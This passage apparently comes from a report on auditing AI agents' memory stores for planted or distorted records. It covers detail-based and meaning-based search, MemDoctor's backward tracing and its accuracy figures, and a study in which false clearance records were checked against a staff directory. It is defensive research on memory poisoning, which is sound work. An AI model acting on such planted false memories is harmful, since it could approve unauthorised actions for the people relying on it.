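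The auditor can also search for unusual details from the false record, such as "41 GB" or "old-exports". Wang and colleagues' software similarly uses numbers, dates and identifiers to detect contaminated memories. A paraphrase such as "storage ran out" contains none of these details, so the auditor should also search by meaning.

Models can help locate errors if the store keeps old versions and source text. *MemDoctor* has a model work backwards from an answer, checking the retrieved records, then records the search missed, then earlier versions, and finally the original conversation. On one benchmark, this corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. In tests with planted distortions, when the researchers didn't tell the model whether its answer was correct, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. If every record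 repeats the same mistake, a model can't detect it from memory alone.

Outside evidence can keep an agent from acting on a false memory, and using it doesn't require lineage. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave three models a reliable staff directory alongside the false record of Alice's clearance. The models refused every unauthorised request and still approved the legitimate ones. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) considers rereading current source records instead of repairing memory, and finds this cheaper than every memory system tested when the records are short.

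If the raw log is gone as well, the auditor can't recover the true origin of most records. The safest course is to mark them all as "origin unknown" and recheck them before any consequential action. Rechecking works for facts that someone can still observe, such as the current free space, but it can't establish how full the disk was at 02:00 a month ago. Unless another system recorded that, the agent should store the cause of the failure as unknown.
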